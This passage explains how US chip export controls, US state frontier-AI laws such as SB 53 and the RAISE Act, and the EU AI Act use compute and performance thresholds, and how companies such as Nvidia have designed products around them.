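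The rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s, so slowing a chip with a reversible software setting would not have exempted it. Nvidia still lost little by the change, because it could sell nearly the same product without a licence, whereas a licence application for the original would almost certainly have failed.

### Total processing performance and performance density

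A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised rule dropped link speed as a test, National Law Review notes. A chip that reached 4,800 now needed a licence however slow its links were, which ended sales of the A800 and H800.

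The revision also clarified how to calculate a chip's score, because companies had complained that there were several ways to do it. The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), is 2 × M × b. M is the highest number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can theoretically perform per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in the longest number being multiplied. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so it counts as two operations. Data sheets normally count it the same way, so TPP is usually the advertised speed times the number of bits. The H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

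Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits stops a company from lowering the chip's score by quoting a different number format. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about the same for both. Where the formats give different scores, the highest one counts. Manufacturers advertise higher speeds for calculations that skip zeros, but those figures don't count toward the score.

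A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer order more chips that were each a little slower. The agency therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistor designs. If a company divided the H100, which measures 814 mm², into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but a density of about 19. Each would still need a licence, because the rule also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

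Dividing it into ten chips would reduce each one's TPP to 1,583, so that no limit applied. But the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which makes the loophole less useful than it looks.

The 2023 rule sorted data-centre chips for China into two tiers.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Apply for a licence, which the agency would presume to deny |
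| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, which the agency would presume to deny |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notify the agency and wait 25 days for any objection |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notify the agency and wait 25 days for any objection |

The lower tier is a filter, like a merger filing threshold. The rule covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres only if their TPP was 4,800 or more, and exporters of those chips could use the notification procedure.

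### Why the H20 was still useful

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below even the notification tier. It performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. This is less than half of the 4,800 limit, but only 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 at which an exporter might have had to notify the agency. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs at least 750 mm² of silicon to keep its density at or below 3.2. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 and disabled most of its computing capacity, so the H20's density is only about 2.9. It is hard to see a reason for disabling so much of a large chip other than to fit the rule.

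| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
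| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

On paper, it takes nearly seven H20s to match the computing speed of one H100. But Nvidia could restore the H20's links to 900 GB/s because the export controls no longer limited link speed. It could also give the H20 faster memory than the H100 had, because neither rule's formula included memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read data from its memory chips.

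Memory bandwidth matters most when people run a trained model. A language model produces text one token at a time, and a simple one has to read all its parameters from memory for each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each, an H20 can read those 70 gigabytes in 17.5 milliseconds, while an H100 needs 20.9. The calculations for one token take the H20 only about half a millisecond at 8 bits. A single user would therefore get up to 57 tokens a second from the H20 and 48 from the H100.

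The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many people at once. The chip can read the parameters once for all users, but it has to do more calculations for each additional user. In this example, the calculations start to slow the H20 down at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. A busy chatbot service would therefore still prefer H100s. The example leaves out the text of each conversation, which the chip also has to keep in memory and reread. Long conversations make the H20 compare more favorably with the H100.

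### The commerce secretary's warning

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies against designing products around a particular "cut line" that would still let China do advanced AI work. If they did, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

If companies believed her, they could no longer assume that a chip just below the published limits was safe to sell. But the government did not act the next day. Nvidia sold the H20 throughout 2024, and officials waited until April 2025 to tell the company that it needed a licence. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 chips and parts it could no longer use.

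Officials imposed the requirement by writing to the company, which is faster than revising a public rule but gives other firms less information for planning. Announcing a change in advance also has a drawback, because companies can act before it takes effect. When companies asked for longer notice of new controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. American companies similarly rushed to file mergers before a longer notification form took effect.

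The H20 requirement was a near-ban only until the summer of 2025, when the administration agreed to license the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. But Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

### New limits for the H200

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, with larger and faster memory.

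The rule followed in January. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency reviews licence applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It still presumes it will refuse applications for chips that reach either limit. Whether a chip needs a licence at all still depends on the much lower 2023 figures.

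*BIS Reverses Course*, by the chip-infrastructure company Introl, lists the MI325X's TPP as 20,800 and its memory bandwidth as 6,000 GB/s. Its TPP is just 1 per cent below the limit. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit an existing limit, whereas the government had already decided to allow the MI325X and set the limit slightly above it. A product just below a threshold was therefore not always designed to avoid a restriction.

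The 2026 rule is also harder to design around. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must also show that the total computing performance it ships to China in that model is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so on this wording its allowance would be zero. An H20 might therefore not qualify, although the far more powerful H200 does.

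Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm their specifications. The exporter must explain any changes to the chip since its launch, certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, and describe how the buyer will keep military users from accessing the chips remotely. An application that meets all these conditions will be considered, but the agency can still refuse it.

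### Sales and policy in late 2026

By 11 May 2026, the agency had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July despite these approvals.

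Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending on 25 October. But in November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports, citing Reuters. Beijing restricts imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. These restrictions also held back sales, possibly more than the American limits did.

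Case-by-case review gives officials much more influence than a fixed limit does. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The approved buyers included Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025 as linked to China's military. Eastland and Ford expected the disclosures to strengthen calls in Congress for tighter controls (*US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). The agency's spokesperson answered that the January rule imposed significant extra security requirements on applicants.

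On 16 November, the administration also moved to limit chip sales to data centres abroad that plan to rent computing power to Chinese companies. The performance limits had never dealt with this well, because they depend on where a chip goes, and the chip's user can be in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had expressed concern about such remote access in 2023. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions.

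### DeepSeek's training on H800s

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months, using about 2.8 million chip-hours (roughly 3 × 10^24 operations). This is strong evidence that cutting link speed to 400 GB/s did not prevent a Chinese company from training a highly capable model.

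The H800's slower links may have hindered DeepSeek. Its engineers wrote special software so that the chips could calculate and communicate at the same time, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. Some of this work would have been useful on H100s too, and nobody has trained the same model on both chips, so the size of the effect is unknown. The slower links may mostly have created extra engineering work that only a talented team could do.

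V3 also does not show that the 2023 limits failed. Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s to China for most of 2023, and the revised rule could not recall chips already delivered, which were still working a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests that the tighter controls were having some effect.

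DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at about $5.6 million, which people also cited as proof that advanced AI had become cheap. That figure assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leaves out staff, earlier research and failed experiments. It is little help in estimating how many chips a company needs to stay competitive over several years.

Financial Express reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H800 but faster memory and links.

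### Gaming, weaker chips and the wrong measure

The H800 comes closest to gaming the rule. Nvidia cut the link speed by more than half but left the computing speed unchanged, and the agency concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. In Nvidia's defence, the government had published a description of the chips it was willing to let China buy, and Nvidia built a chip that fit it. If link speed had mattered as much as the 2022 rule implied, the H800 would have been substantially less capable. The agency could have covered the H800 from the start by requiring a licence for chips that met either the link speed or the computing speed condition, rather than both, but this would have covered many more products.

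The H20 is better evidence that the limits worked. Nvidia had to cut the H100's computing speed by about 85 per cent, so training a model on H20s takes far more chips, electricity and engineering than training it on H100s. The revised limits were stated to be for controlling chips used to train AI, and by that measure the H20 was much less dangerous than the H800.

But the government also worried about military planning and surveillance, which depend on running models as well as training them. The formula did not capture how well a chip runs models because it left out memory bandwidth. This omission became more serious after Nvidia designed the H20. From late 2024, developers released reasoning models, which generate long chains of text before answering and are trained partly by attempting problems many times. Both their use and their training depend more heavily on generating text, which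 the H20 does well. Computing speed therefore became a poorer guide to a chip's usefulness, an example of proxy drift.

Adding memory bandwidth to the test closes that gap, but designers can still tailor chips to the new limits. The 2026 rule relies more on its other conditions, especially American sales and limits on volume, which a designer can't satisfy by disabling part of a chip. But exporters can no longer tell from a data sheet whether they may sell a product. Nvidia told the Associated Press that the review and licensing process for the H200 took more than half a year.

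## The 10^26 training-compute threshold in US law

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, covering those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A training run of that size would take 100,000 chips about 29 days if each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that rate. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million. The 10^26 threshold has stayed the same since it appeared in a presidential order in 2023, whereas the Commerce Department has repeatedly revised its chip limits since 2022.

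### Executive Order 14110 and the Treasury rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order as the first real example of a compute threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Such a model needs much less compute than a chatbot but might still help someone design a pathogen.

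Officials have said little publicly about why they chose these figures. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that American and European regulators set different thresholds without explaining their reasons in detail. The order's thresholds were meant to be temporary, pending consultation and technical revision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A Treasury rule that took effect the same month restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. It prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological, and requires investors to report certain other deals involving systems above 10^23. The Treasury's threshold for prohibiting deals is therefore ten times lower than the order's threshold for general models and ten times higher for biological models. The two sets of figures seem unlikely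 to have come from a single estimate of the danger.

The two measures had different purposes, however. DeepSeek trained V3, one of China's best models, with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, so a 10^26 threshold would not have covered it. Under the Treasury rule, that much compute can require a notification but is too little to trigger the prohibition.

### Newsom's veto and SB 53

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a covered model and be able to shut the model down. A covered model that was fine-tuned, or trained further, with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have counted as a new covered model.

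Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialized models could be at least as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that the bill might hold back useful innovation. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 had partly addressed the concern about specialized models by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but SB 53 has no lower threshold for any specialized models.

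SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure, so it does less damage if it covers a harmless model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) divides developers into two tiers. Any developer that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold must publish basic facts about it on release, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

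The fuller duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

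The count of operations includes fine-tuning and other later training. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25 has passed the threshold. But a developer is covered only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach 10^26, so a small firm that adapts someone else's large model does not seem to be covered.

### New York and Illinois follow California

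New York's legislature had written a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The act also covered distillation, which is training a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities.

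Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates the amended version to 27 March 2026. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not prohibit deployment and has no distillation clause or cost test. It adopts California's revenue test and keeps the 10^26 threshold, which the two states already shared.

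Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. The law's main addition is a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies as the first such requirement in the country.

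| Text | Training compute | Money test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Report to the federal government |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut down |
| Treasury rule (in force 2025) | Over 10^25, or 10^24 for biological data; notification over 10^23 | None | Avoid or report certain investments |
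| SB 53 (in force 2026) | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the full duties | Risk framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE as first signed | Over 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Compute cost over $100 million, or $5 million if distilled | No deployment at unreasonable risk |
| RAISE as amended (in force 2027) | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the full duties | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours |
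| SB 315 (in force 2027) | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the full duties | Similar to RAISE, plus yearly audits |

The 10^26 threshold seems to have spread mainly because legislators had an existing figure to copy. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that SB 315 uses the same figure as the 2023 order, which had been revoked well before any of the three state laws passed. If legislators had worked out for themselves how much compute makes a model dangerous, they would probably have reached different answers, as the Treasury did, and they might have kept a separate threshold for biological models.

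The 10^26 threshold was also reasonable to copy because it excludes universities and most start-ups. Anthropic called it "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53, but warned that it might miss some powerful models. A critic at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called compute an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk. Both could be right. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 might have worked just as well, but neither was already in use.

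States also have a good reason to share a threshold, even a mediocre one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible in those states, wherever it is based. If the thresholds differed, the same model could be regulated in Illinois but not in New York.

### What revenue and cost tests change

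A threshold based on compute alone would impose the same duties on a company with billions in sales and a start-up with none. The California legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so it made the heavier duties depend on revenue. The first version of RAISE instead applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for the models it covered, according to JD Supra.

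The two tests can treat the same developer very differently. Each hypothetical company in this table has trained one large model.

| Developer | Training compute | Compute cost | Revenue last year | RAISE as first signed | SB 53 and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | 3 × 10^26 | $417 million | $200 billion | Covered | Full duties |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $278 million | $40 million | Covered | Basic duties |
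| Software firm with cheap chips | 1.2 × 10^26 | $83 million | $600 million | Not covered | Full duties |
| Retailer with a distilled model | 5 × 10^24 | $7 million | $2 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

The revenue test exempts the start-up from most duties, although its model may be as dangerous as the search company's. Because the test is based on the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also release a powerful model months before the full duties apply to it. Counting affiliates' revenue does stop a large company from avoiding the duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

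A cost test would cover the start-up, but it weakens as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, any training run that exceeds 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million. At $1, a developer could reach 1.44 × 10^26 operations before spending that much, so the cost test would in effect raise the compute threshold by 44 per cent without a change in the law.

The distillation clause was narrower than it seemed. The retailer's $7 million model would have counted as a frontier model under the first version of RAISE, but the duties would not have applied to the retailer because it had not spent $100 million on compute. The clause would mostly have covered smaller models made by companies that were already large developers. A competitor that cheaply copied a leading model's abilities would have avoided the duties, which limits what New York lost by dropping the clause.

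### Staying below the threshold

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that developers might stop training just short of the 10^26 threshold to avoid regulation, and worry that the resulting models would be more error-prone and biased than fully trained ones. They name no developer that has done this.

The state laws give developers little reason to stay below 10^26 operations. Crossing the threshold adds few obligations for a company with revenue below $500 million, which mainly has to publish a page of product information and report serious incidents. Larger companies take on more obligations, but the leading ones had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 lets them put the required disclosures in documents they publish anyway. The amended RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million, according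 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer in close competition with others would probably lose more than that by releasing a weaker model.

The temptation to stay below 10^26 operations should be strongest for a large company that is not trying to build the best model and would be content with 9 × 10^25. The Illinois audits will increase that temptation. Outsiders might not notice if such a company stopped training early, because they can't easily check how much compute a developer used. The company could also have stopped to save money rather than to avoid the law.

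### Compute as a first filter

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should regulate advanced AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), came out in June 2025 and advises against using training compute alone. It argues that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as an initial filter that picks out developers for closer scrutiny with little effort.

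They start from the principle that a threshold should match the purpose of the law. To protect start-ups, a legislature could exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To prevent misuse, it could test what models can do, and to limit damage from widespread use, it could count users, as the EU's Digital Services Act does. They also ask how early a developer can know that it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check it.

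Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, so a compute threshold can trigger duties concerning the training itself, whereas test results and user numbers come too late for that. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an earlier AI rule in New York had little effect because companies decided for themselves whether it applied to them.

SB 53 follows the advice only in part. Its second test is revenue, which shows whether a company can afford to comply but not whether its model is dangerous. The closer assessment of danger is left to the company, which must describe its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess its models against them. The Act does not let regulators exempt a harmless model above 10^26 or add a dangerous one below it. Crossing the threshold therefore does not trigger an official inquiry, whereas a merger filing leads to a review by the competition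 agencies.

Under a disclosure law, missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one. The Act does little about dangerous models below the threshold except encourage developers to report incidents voluntarily.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A legislature could also drop the model threshold and regulate companies directly, for example every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The reasoning is that many dangers arise from how a company works. Poor security could let a thief steal a model, or a company could do harm with a model it uses only internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine a company's systems, hardware and governance together, because testing a model in isolation can give a misleading picture of the risk.

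Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a company. DeepSeek showed that a fairly small company can build an influential model, and even Anthropic and OpenAI could look small if a regulator counted employees. Such thresholds would also cover large companies in other industries that are merely experimenting with AI.

A test based on AI spending would avoid the last problem, since a bank or carmaker that is only experimenting would spend too little to meet it. It could still miss a company that builds dangerous models cheaply. It would also lead to accounting disputes like those over variable cost in predatory pricing cases. For example, a company might record the cost of the same chips under either customer service operations or research.

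The state laws already combine the two approaches. A single large training run brings a company under the law, but the framework it must then publish also covers its security, governance and internal use of models. This gives regulators some of the benefits of company-based regulation without requiring them to define AI spending. However, the laws don't cover a company with poor security if all its models stay below the 10^26 threshold.

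### Reviewing the number

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions. The legislature would have to make any change. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish its first annual report, including any recommended amendments, by 1 January 2028.

California's reviewers must consider whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria closely match the practical questions in the California report, and they favour compute over capability tests. The reviewers must also consider thresholds used elsewhere and align with any federal definition that suits the Act's purposes. As more states adopt 10^26, each state will find it harder to justify a different number.

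The reviewers will also have to decide what the threshold is for. Crowell & Moring reported in 2026 that a handful of models exceeded 10^26, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under the Act, the definition should cover models at the frontier, which suggests raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. But according to its findings, models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, which would be a reason to lower the threshold.

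These two aims would soon lead to very different thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the compute used for leading models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024, and that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If both trends continued for three years, a threshold meant to follow the largest models would have to rise from 10^26 to between 6 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^28, while one meant to stay at the same level of ability would have to fall to about 6 × 10^24. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 would achieve neither aim, though developers would know what to expect.

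Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of ability tests. That definition would move with the frontier without anyone amending it. But they acknowledge that measures such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. A developer deciding whether to start a training run can't know how its model will compare with models that competitors haven't finished.

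### Compute caps in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements converge much less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify compute thresholds, with caps that differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Aaron Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues those above 10^25. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) would both set the cap at 10^27 and require licences from 10^25.

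Part of the reason is that these caps are prohibitions. An advocate who thinks a model trained with 10^25 operations could be catastrophic cannot accept a limit of 10^27 to reach agreement, whereas a state senator can accept a disclosure threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. There is also no treaty in force with a number everyone could copy.

Inspectors must also be able to enforce a treaty threshold against people who hide their facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres with the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because data centres of that size need large, distinctive cooling equipment. A facility with 100 of these chips fits in a 12-metre container and looks ordinary from outside.

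At the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, so anyone trying to break that limit sooner would need a larger and more visible site. But the 100 chips in the container could reach 10^24 in less than ten months. The lowest cap would therefore be by far the hardest to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that treaty thresholds would have to fall as algorithms improve, which would make hidden sites even harder to find.

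## The EU presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. Crossing it creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also regulate a model below the threshold, and it can change the number without new legislation. California's law gives regulators none of these powers.

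### The presumption and the rebuttal

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Its heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. No agreed test for this exists, so regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

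The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties, developers define their own risk tiers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it expects developers to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run starts, and to notify it if the estimate is above 10^25. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

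A developer can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. Its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question, the same standard ByteDance faced under the Digital Markets Act. Making the argument does not suspend the developer's duties. The Commission will ignore safeguards at this stage, because a model with good safeguards still has risks that someone must keep managing.

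A developer that notifies before training will find a rebuttal hard to prepare, because it has no model to test and can offer only forecasts, such as expected benchmark scores. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by four outside researchers for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes this difficulty and suggests comparing the planned model with existing ones. It also suggests that developers notify in stages, with more detail once training is complete.

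The best argument for rebuttal may come from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. The Commission accepts that this level rises over time, so a company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 could argue that its model is well behind the leaders, even if the same model would have been among the best in 2023. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, which should help a company whose model is only slightly above it.

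### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results and number of users. Six months after the designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

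ESM3, a protein-generating model that the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, is a hard case. It was trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. The argument for designating it is that a model that can design working proteins might also help someone design a toxin or alter a virus, a danger that depends little on how its compute compares with a chatbot's. Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, would have covered it.

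The main argument against designating ESM3 is that the Commission can only designate a general-purpose model. ESM3 can do several things within biology, such as predict a protein's structure and propose a sequence for a given function, but it can't write a letter or a computer program. The guidelines treat a model trained only to predict weather or simulate physical systems as too narrow, however much compute it used. The Commission could much more easily designate a chatbot trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. Designation can therefore correct a threshold that is slightly too high for general models, but it may not cover the specialized models that Governor Newsom worried about when he vetoed SB 1047.

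### Smaller models and modified models

The guidelines add a lower number to decide which models are general-purpose. The Commission's indicator is training compute above 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

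Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because several of the models the draft was based on were academic or non-profit research projects, which it considered unrepresentative. It then looked at eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23.

The indicator of 10^23 operations can be wrong in both directions. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 operations, exceeds the threshold and generates text, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one thing. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

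Another threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional, and the available figures support that. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main training run. DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of its compute budget for the later training that produced its reasoning model R1, so another company doing that work would also have stayed below the threshold.

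If the modifier does not know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^26 operations and kept the figure secret. A company that modified it could face the full duties after using 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of what it could use if it knew the figure.

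### Counting the operations

The guidelines let developers count training operations by parameters or by hardware. With the parameter method, developers count six operations per parameter for each training token, with about two to run the token through the model and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25.

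The hardware method multiplies the chips' running time by their top speed and their utilisation (the share of that speed they achieved). Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on H100 chips and a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. At 40 per cent, the total is 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16 per cent more than the first estimate.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The compute count should be based on the 37 billion, since it should include only the operations the chips perform.

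| Model | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters (incorrect) | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

The hardware method is less precise for DeepSeek-V3. Its training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to about 4 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed. But DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, and using that speed doubles the estimate to 8 × 10^24. All these totals are below the threshold, but a model three times as large could be on either side of it.

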